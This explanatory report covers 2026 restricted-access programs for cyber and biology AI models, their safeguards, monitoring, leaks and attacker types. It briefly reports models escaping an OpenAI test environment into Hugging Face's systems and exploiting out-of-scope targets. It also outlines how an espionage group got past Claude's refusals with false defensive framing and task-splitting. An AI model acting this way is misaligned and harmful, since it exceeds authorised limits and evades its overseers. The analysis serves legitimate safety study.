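| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | Still fewer trained refusals | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own refusals block nearly as many of these requests as the full public safeguards do. The benefit of Blue must come from ordinary defensive tasks that the system-level safeguards block by mistake, which this test doesn't measure. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

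OpenAI did not publish the number of requests in the test. The rate also measures willingness rather than skill, since a model can comply with a request and still write an exploit that doesn't work. The evidence that the extra training improved skill is mixed. GPT-5.6 Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. On ExploitBench, a harder test that involves the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600 turns. Sol also scored higher on finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports.

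GPT-5.6 Cyber's main advantage at launch was therefore that it would do tasks the general model refused. The general model already had much of the skill those tasks required.

Refusals can also restrain the model when no human is misusing it. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model got out of an OpenAI test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to ExploitGym. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that OpenAI was testing them with reduced cyber refusals at the time. GPT-5.6 Cyber was not involved. But OpenAI acknowledges that reducing a model's safeguards adds risk from misalignment as well as misuse, and any customer using an unlocked version takes on some of that risk.

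OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's figures, that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In June, GPT-5.5 Cyber had scored 39.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That is higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber's score, even though OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Cyber outperforms it. OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a more tightly isolated set-up in between, which probably explains the difference. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, but each company's score comes from different tasks.

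GPT-6 Cyber seems to be more skilled at cyber tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the general model of the same generation, as well as less likely to refuse them. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most of these tasks even when Astra does not refuse. On a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%.

OpenAI also reported that the model stays within its permitted targets more reliably. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 94.49% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93%, which cuts failures from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400. A customer that runs the model thousands of times could still expect a few failures, although OpenAI recorded none when it added a deployment prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model.

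Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, even with Daybreak Blue. This is the only test that compares its willingness with that of GPT-6 Cyber, which completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, implying about 20 tasks in all. Because the tasks were stated openly, Astra's refusal rate is weak evidence of how it would respond to deliberate misuse, where the user hides the purpose or keeps rewording the request until the model complies.

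### What changes when the public version ships

The release of Fable 5 gave anyone with an account access to a Mythos-class model. An attacker could then skip the vetting and try to get past the safeguards.

The lack of safety evidence that had justified the restriction then became a problem for the public version. Releasing Fable 5 committed Anthropic to the claim that it now had the safeguards it had described as missing in its Glasswing update. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted users could not support that claim, because vetting them did not show how hard Fable 5's safeguards were to defeat.

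Better vetting can't make up for weak public safeguards. In the previous section's invented example, 10 hostile applicants got past the reviewers. If 10,000 other people try to misuse the public version and 0.1% of them get past its safeguards, another 10 people gain the unlocked abilities, and even perfect vetting wouldn't stop them. In practice, more than 0.1% could succeed, because one person who finds a way past the safeguards can publish it for everyone else.

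Fifty trials without a safeguard failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. If every trial is independent and safeguards fail with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible given the result, which is about 6% for 50 trials. Ruling out 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and they would have to resemble what real attackers do.

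Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs also seem to differ in how much the model itself resists an attacker who gets past the outer layer. Opus 5.5 completed two-thirds of its CyScenarioBench trials after Anthropic removed the safeguards, so its trained refusals were at most a modest obstacle to that work. Sol still refused 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests under Daybreak Blue. The two tests are different, and nobody tried to talk Sol out of refusing in OpenAI's, but Sol's own refusals seem to be the stronger defense. Because of them, OpenAI has to train and test a separate model before approved defenders can do advanced work. When it launched GPT-5.6 Cyber, it had judged the model to be below its "Critical" level but had not yet published a system card, which describes a model's safety tests.

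The general models are also getting stronger. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users, scored 61.7%. By that measure, the model Anthropic sold to the public with safeguards was better at cyberattacks than the restricted model it had released weeks earlier. OpenAI is in the same position with Astra, which meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported. Neither company can justify releasing these public models by arguing that they are incapable of serious harm.

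Restricted tiers indirectly help the public safeguards. A developer that can send penetration testers to a vetted program can more easily block their requests in the public version. Without such a program, customers would press harder for looser settings. In its October announcement, reproduced in Spanish in NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, Anthropic described the public safeguards as conservative and said they block most malicious activity. Blocking most of it is still a modest claim for a model with these abilities.

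Public access also gives competitors and criminals a way to copy the model. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked new API accounts from using one publicly documented technique. Existing accounts kept the old behaviour for the time being, to limit disruption to customers.

### Outside tests of the public safeguards

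Anthropic commissioned two outside organizations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and had the AI security company Gray Swan run automated tests. The company reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in the worst category. It reported the same for Fable 5 and Opus 5.

This is better evidence than the 50 trials, because the testers were trying to defeat the safeguards. But Anthropic chose the testers and summarized their findings, and its announcement does not name the two organizations. The result also depends on what counts as critical. Developers and governments have no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks, so Anthropic has proposed one. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unlock minor bad behaviour and others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs, so the testers could have found many lesser jailbreaks without finding a critical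 one.

Anthropic also opened a program for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers disclose flaws. Outsiders choose what to try, but Anthropic reviews what they send.

The safeguards argument that Clymer and colleagues worked through requires knowing how many hours testers spent for each harmful request they got answered, and the launch announcement for Fable 5.1 doesn't include that number. If testers got no harmful requests answered, a launch announcement would read the same whether they had tried for 20 hours or 2,000, but only the longer test would be good evidence that the safeguards could withstand a patient attacker.

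## Restricted access for biology and chemistry

Anthropic and OpenAI also run access programs for life scientists, because some research in biology and chemistry is hard to distinguish from weapons work. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and argues that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

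### How the danger differs from hacking

Giving trusted biology researchers early access to an AI model reduces the danger more slowly than giving it to software maintainers does. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can repair it, and the repair protects everyone who installs the update. A laboratory that learns how a mutation could make a virus deadlier still has to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and get it to people.

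The harm may also be impossible to contain. A developer that catches a hacker after the first attack can ban the account and prevent the second. If the first attack releases a contagious pathogen, banning the account won't stop the outbreak. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the worst case is smaller, but the developer still has to catch misuse before the attack.

Vetting should be easier in biology, because most life scientists work for institutions that already oversee dangerous experiments. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), bases its checks on those used by companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for a signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.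 The companies are also a second barrier, because someone still has to make the DNA that a model designs.

Cybersecurity access programs have to allow help with attacks because penetration testers need working exploits. Almost nobody has a legitimate need for a working biological weapon, so a developer can help vetted scientists with research and still refuse to help anyone with weapons.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

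When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately rerouted almost all biology questions. It estimated that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop and retrained it. In its own tests, this cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork.

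Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. These restrictions affect many people who never work with pathogens, because molecular design includes designing cancer drugs. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places on its Claude plans, it limited biologists and chemists to Opus models.

Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government for professionals who need more access. The Decoder had reported in June that selected researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. Anthropic took a more cautious approach and gives participants Mythos models with safeguards adapted to professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist in the program doesn't get the hacking abilities that vetted security teams have. The program also covers Opus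 and Sonnet models.

In September only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. The program was then an invitation-only beta, and Anthropic had described its vetting only in general terms, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By late November life scientists could apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, a policy that may deter drug companies with unpublished compounds.

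The public models are catching up in biology as well. Anthropic reports scores of 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Here too, only imperfect safeguards keep the restricted ability from the public. IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts on its benchmark.

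### OpenAI's routes for life scientists

OpenAI offers several kinds of access, which differ in who can apply and which model they get.

| Route | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose mission fits the research they propose | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work |
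| Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Rosalind 5.5, for tasks such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments |
| Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of them, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |

GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for life sciences research, including medicinal chemistry. OpenAI gave Rosalind 5.5 extra training on biology data and says the model's beneficial biological abilities exceed those of the general GPT-5.5. OpenAI rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical".

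OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current terms for access to Rosalind. Academic labs at US universities can apply through a separate plan, which excludes the programming interface that lets other software use the model. Approved organizations may use Rosalind only for internal work. OpenAI vets Discovery users less than Research users but monitors them more strictly.

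When OpenAI launched Rosalind, it asked applicants for research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. OpenAI's *Request access* also mentions a government ID check for the person who submits the form. Under the terms for general models in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may use the access only for activities in its approved application, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

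Large institutions with compliance departments can meet these conditions more easily than new laboratories can. Experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello also worried that tests of legitimacy tend to favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. OpenAI's academic plan excludes all universities outside the United States, regardless of their biosafety records.

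Approved users still face limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company will keep blocking answers associated with weaponization "or other acute risks" for approved customers. OpenAI has also trained Rosalind 5.5 to avoid giving harmful biological, chemical and cyber assistance. Anthropic's vetted users face classifiers as well. According to IntuitionLabs, Mythos 5.1 runs them for the same categories of request as Fable 5, but with a different threshold.

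OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate scheme that gives access to vetted developers and government partners who build tools for preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats.

### Specialized biological models

Language models are only part of the problem. Scientists also use smaller models trained directly on protein structures or genomes. They often publish these models in full, so users can remove any safeguards.

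Carter and Butchello propose basing access decisions on how much a tool could help someone cause harm and whether the user downloads it or uses it on the developer's servers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Covers many forms of life, with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
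| Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use it |

If the developer hosts the model, the entry requirement is one step looser because the developer can watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run the model. At the low risk level, a developer might confirm an institutional email address. At the medium level, it might add a video call or ID check and look for publications. At the high level, it would also verify the project, for example through grant documents.

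A tool's level goes up if its makers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Someone who downloads a broad model at the low level could train it further on pathogen data and bring it closer to the high level. The only safeguard after the download is a licence agreement, which a malicious user can ignore.

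Developers also have to assign the risk levels themselves, and many lack the biosecurity expertise to do it well. Carter and Butchello point them to a 2025 rubric from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe for assessing what a tool could contribute to misuse. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes another proposal, published in *Science* in 2026, which would govern the biological data used to train these models. Controlling the data can work when it isn't already public, because people can't recreate the model from the published code alone.

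No developer appears to have adopted NTI's framework as written, but several already do something similar. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins, and gives the weights to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale hosts its ESM3 model and publishes a smaller version for academic research. Both arrangements also protect a commercial product, so they are weak evidence that developers would accept restrictions purely for safety.

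Microsoft's case is closer to what NTI has in mind. Its researchers studied whether AI tools could disguise dangerous DNA sequences to get past DNA makers' screening. Microsoft then set up tiered access to the study's data and tools with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform for data and biological AI tools. A month after NTI's framework came out, Yassif of NTI wrote that NTI still had to define its risk tiers precisely and build a demonstration platform.

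None of these measures can withdraw a model that is already public, and open models may become more useful as general models improve. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design tools, and two outside organizations tested the resulting designs in the laboratory. Nearly half bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. The specialized tools were freely available, and Anthropic restricted only the general model that could use them well. Restricting the general model therefore still helps, though less against a team of experts who can run the open tools themselves.

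### How much models help an attacker

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, in which 153 people attempted laboratory work, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The completion rate for the core sequence of tasks was 5.2% in the group with models and 6.6% in the internet-only group.

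These percentages represent very few people. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with a model and five without, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success or nearly tripling it. The trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Most beginners failed with or without a model, which suggests that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

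In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could make them substantially more capable. It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

The two findings can both be true. Hong and colleagues tested beginners, whereas a well-resourced group can hire people with laboratory experience. It may need help choosing an approach, designing molecules or working out why an experiment failed, and a model can give that help in text. The models were also about a year of progress apart. By August, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The two parts of the system card's judgement are also consistent, because a model could speed up work on a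 known weapon without helping anyone invent a new one.

Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved at the bench, but with older models and too few participants. Anthropic's judgement is about a current model and a more dangerous kind of attacker, but nobody can ethically test that judgement by watching a weapons program use Mythos. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on expert red-teaming, automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier, and kept the same restrictions on research biology.

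SecureBio read an unredacted version of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment and 110 pages of additional material, according to IntuitionLabs. An outside reviewer can catch bad reasoning but can't supply the missing experiment. A trial comparing trained biologists with and without a 2026 model, on harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones, would come much closer to measuring the risk Anthropic describes.

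## Monitoring inside the restricted group, and leaks out of it

Anthropic and OpenAI vet most customers once, but an approved customer can keep its access for months. In that time staff leave, thieves steal logins, and a customer that lied on its application can start using the model for the purpose it hid. The companies therefore keep checking how approved users behave.

### How the companies watch approved users

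On June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. One version can look like an oddly worded question, but the whole series is easy to recognize as an attack. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look like routine computer work until a classifier scans many requests together.

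Automated systems check the stored data first. By default no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the data unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If nothing in the first month triggers a flag, an attacker who works slowly enough could still be active after the earliest records are deleted.

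Members of the Cyber Verification Program must accept retention and, by default, human review of flagged activity. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access at any time if it sees them violating its policies. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users continuously, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

Both companies try to match what a user does to what they approved. Anthropic uses different classifier settings for each tier, and OpenAI ties approval to a named organization, workspace and project.

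These checks can't determine whether a particular attack is authorized, because that depends on a contract the model doesn't have. OpenAI tells Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but neither company appears to check each target against a list of approved systems. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

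### Customers who cannot let anyone keep their data

Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that Anthropic's June rule overrode those agreements for the new models. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle information that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A company that adds a new holder of its data may also have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

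On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed another, a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies. In both, software looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, so somebody still has to store the data.

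| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data stays | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with only the customer holding the keys |
| Who receives the details of an alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff do | They do not have to review anything | They see the type and severity of the alert and can act on it |

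Both designs suit cases where the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if its login has been stolen, and its security team can investigate faster than an AI company could. Anthropic's system specifically checks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

Alerts sent to the customer work less well if the customer is the attacker. If a criminal group passed the vetting by posing as a security firm, the alerts would show the criminals what the system detects. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens when a customer ignores a flag. OpenAI can cut off the account, but it can learn little from a category and a severity score about a customer with Daybreak Red, whose approved work includes writing exploits. OpenAI would have to ask that customer for an explanation, and the customer decides what to share.

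Anthropic has also made exceptions to its 30-day retention rule while its new system is unfinished. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, eligible customers can still get temporary zero retention on the Fable models for internal use. Organizations with an exemption can also use the Cyber Verification Program, including its Mythos models, without retention. Immediate classifiers still apply to them, but Anthropic can't search their past requests for the patterns it cited as the reason for the rule. Some organizations with unlocked versions may therefore get less scrutiny than an ordinary business using Fable.

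OpenAI has closed more of this gap. It says Daybreak projects that use its API with zero retention generally also need Private Safety Processing.

### The Mythos Preview breach

A small group in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, based on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

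The group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. An earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, also helped by exposing information about Anthropic's practices, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and the breach required no wrongdoing by the organizations Anthropic had picked for Glasswing, so stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented it.

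Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that environment. The statement does not say that Anthropic detected the access itself, which suggests that the company learned of it from journalists.

The known harm was slight. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, the group used Mythos for things like "building simple websites", and a member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models too. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* adds that the group avoided cybersecurity work partly because it might have alerted Anthropic. Monitoring may therefore have deterred the group from the most dangerous uses even though it failed to detect the group.

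A classifier that looks for attacks is unlikely to flag someone building a website. Anthropic could have caught the group only by checking who was using the model, for example by comparing each login with a list of authorized users. That list should have been manageable for a launch to about 50 organizations, though not short. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach.

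The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. VKTR reported soon afterwards that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic appears not to have published the results of its investigation, so the claim that the group did nothing dangerous rests mainly on the group's own account.

### Leaked weights and leaked access

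Meta lost control of a restricted model more completely in 2023. On February 24 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a licence that barred commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people were copying them through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown requests, but it could not delete the copies.

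As with any downloadable model, the developer can't cut off someone who has a leaked weight file or see their prompts. In the Mythos case, the group was using a model on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could end the access once it knew about it. But it couldn't take back what the model had already written, so someone who used two weeks of access to find flaws in widely used software would still have the list.

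LLaMA also spread because its smaller versions ran on a single graphics card. The strongest current models need far more hardware, so leaked weights for one of them would mainly help governments, companies and criminal groups that can pay for that hardware, at least at first.

The cybersecurity programs avoid the LLaMA problem by giving customers access to a hosted model instead of the weights. A careless customer could still leak a login, but the weights could leak only from the developer or a cloud provider that runs the model.

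### Stolen accounts, resold accounts and copied models

Anthropic says it has seen thieves use enterprise customers' credentials to misuse its models, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Customers accept login rules at admission, and Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. Anthropic recommends that a customer's software prove its identity each time it needs a new short-lived credential.

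Thieves can also sell the access they steal. Borecraft's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* repeats a claim that resellers in China use stolen credentials, secretly substitute other models, and collect customers' prompts and answers to sell as training data. The page is a reposted headline, so it is weak evidence about the size of the market, and it doesn't mention unlocked versions. But an attacker who bought a stolen account with Red Team Access would skip the vetting, and the developer would see the activity under a legitimate customer's name.

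OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling the access or passing other people's requests through it. The ban deters firms that could lose their approval but not someone who has stolen the access, so the developer also has to notice when one account is behaving like many people. Zero retention makes this harder, because the signs are usually spread across days of requests.

Distillation lets competitors copy some of a model's abilities using only its answers, without stealing its weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model on about 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did.

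A red team of 75 could collect as many answers if each member saved about 700, which might take a few weeks of normal work. Volume limits would probably not catch that. Following instructions is a fairly shallow ability, though, and copying exploit-writing skill would probably take far more data and better examples. Anthropic's controls on copying, such as rerouting suspicious requests and blocking a known technique for new accounts, are therefore most useful against large campaigns. A vetted customer is also an attractive source for someone trying to copy the model, because an unlocked version gives answers that the public model would refuse.

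### How the chance of a leak grows with the group

Suppose each approved organization has a chance *p* of leaking its access in any month. The chance that one organization gets through one month without a leak is 1 − *p*. If *n* organizations have access for *m* months, all of them must get through every month, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nm*)

The next table uses invented leak rates, with group sizes close to Project Glasswing's before and after it expanded in June.

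| Monthly chance of a leak per organization | 50 organizations, 2 months | 200 organizations, 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak during the six months would be about 59%. To keep the total risk at 5% for 200 organizations over four months, each organization's chance of a leak would have to be about one in 16,000 per month.

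The formula assumes that every organization has the same chance of a leak every month and that one leak doesn't make another more or less likely. Real organizations share contractors, login providers and cloud services. If a shared supplier causes many of the leaks, they come in clusters. For the same *p*, clustering makes a period with no leaks more likely, but one incident can expose several organizations at once.

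It also leaves out the developer's own suppliers. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance that one of 50 organizations leaks on the first day is about one in 600, yet outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day. That could have been bad luck, but the contractor was a route that *p* doesn't cover. Adding a monthly chance *q* of a leak through the developer's suppliers gives

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*nm*)

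If *q* is 5%, the risk for 50 organizations over two months rises from 10% to 18%. Admitting fewer customers would not reduce the added risk.

The damage also depends on how long each leak lasts. If each organization had a 0.1% risk of a leak per month, 200 organizations would average 0.8 leaks in four months. If each leak lasted two weeks, the minimum length of the Mythos breach, outsiders would have access for about 11 days in total. If the developer found each leak within a day, the total would be less than one day, the same reduction as making leaks 14 times rarer. Faster detection would not help after a weight leak, because nobody can switch off the copies.

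## Which attackers and which risks restricted access screens out

How much damage a leaked or wrongly approved account does depends on who uses it. The forum members who got into Mythos Preview say they used it to build websites. An extortion gang would have used the same login differently, and would probably have obtained it differently too. Identity checks, tier limits and monitoring each work well against some attackers and badly against others.

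### Five kinds of attacker

The judgements in this table rest on the rules of the 2026 access programs and on the cases discussed below it.

| Attacker | Identity checks | Tier limits | Monitoring | Likeliest way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | Stop nearly all, since few will show a passport or invent a company | Stop the rest, because the upper tiers admit only organizations | Rarely needed | A published jailbreak of the public model |
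| Lone malicious person | Stop anyone who would have to apply under their own name | Block a direct application for the strongest tools | Can catch a stolen account whose behaviour changes | Stolen keys |
| Criminal group | Weak, since groups steal verified identities | Force the group to compromise an approved firm | The main defense | Stolen keys, suppliers, a front company |
| State-backed team | Weak, since a state can set up a real company with real staff | Cause delay | Partial, since the team can split an attack into harmless-looking tasks | A front company or a recruited employee |
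| Insider at an approved organization | Nothing, since the organization has already passed | Seat limits reduce the number of such people | The only control, and weak where the job includes writing exploits | The job itself |

Attackers with little skill can still do serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to create ransomware and then sold it. A later collection of cases, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives each group a number prefixed GTG, for Generative Threat Group.

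GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed API keys, then rotated the stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. The campaign ran for a month and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. Short-lived credentials would have helped much more than a passport check at sign-up, which would have made no difference because the hacktivist never signed up.

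The best evidence that restricted access can hold comes from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking systems. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. But the same criminal could get around identity checks. A fake page passed victims through a real identity check, and the criminal kept the verified session. Banks, currency exchanges and AI developers all use checks of this kind. Requiring a physical security key makes a captured session less useful.

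Checks on competence do not separate attackers from defenders either. Two members of GTG-10007, an espionage operation that targeted roughly fifty organizations, were undergraduates in China. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. Security employers look for this kind of background, and an approved organization could easily have hired someone like this. Anthropic's 2025 report also describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a state could use the same method to place an employee inside an approved firm.

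Anthropic reports that the attackers it caught between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on the Fable or Mythos models. Restricted access may explain this, but attackers may also have done well enough with the public models, or misuse of Mythos may have gone unnoticed.

### What vetting would have changed for GTG-1002

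In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

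The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and had it carry out each attack in stages. Claude scouted the target's network, found a flaw, wrote the code to exploit it, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

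The operators first had to get past Claude's trained refusals. They told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was doing defensive testing. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its length, and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts.

GTG-1002's operators typed a false employer into a prompt, which is easy to do. A trusted-access program requires evidence for such claims. Red Team Access, Anthropic's middle tier for security firms, requires documents, certified testers or a public record of finding flaws. To get in, GTG-1002 would have had to build a front company, steal an approved account or recruit someone inside an approved firm. All of these take time and leave names and payments that investigators can follow. But a state has the resources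 to do them, and a group that succeeded would have faced weaker safeguards than GTG-1002 did in 2025, with an official approval to support its cover story.

Vetting also matters only if the public model refuses the same work. In 2025 the public model did that work for GTG-1002. Today's public safeguards blocked every openly stated attack in Anthropic's 50 trials of Opus 5.5, but GTG-1002 had written its requests so that no single one stated the attack.

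Requiring customers to register the systems they test, with the owners' consent, would probably have made the most difference. GTG-1002 would have needed to forge about 30 consents, and a phone call to any of the supposed clients could have exposed it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to require such registration.

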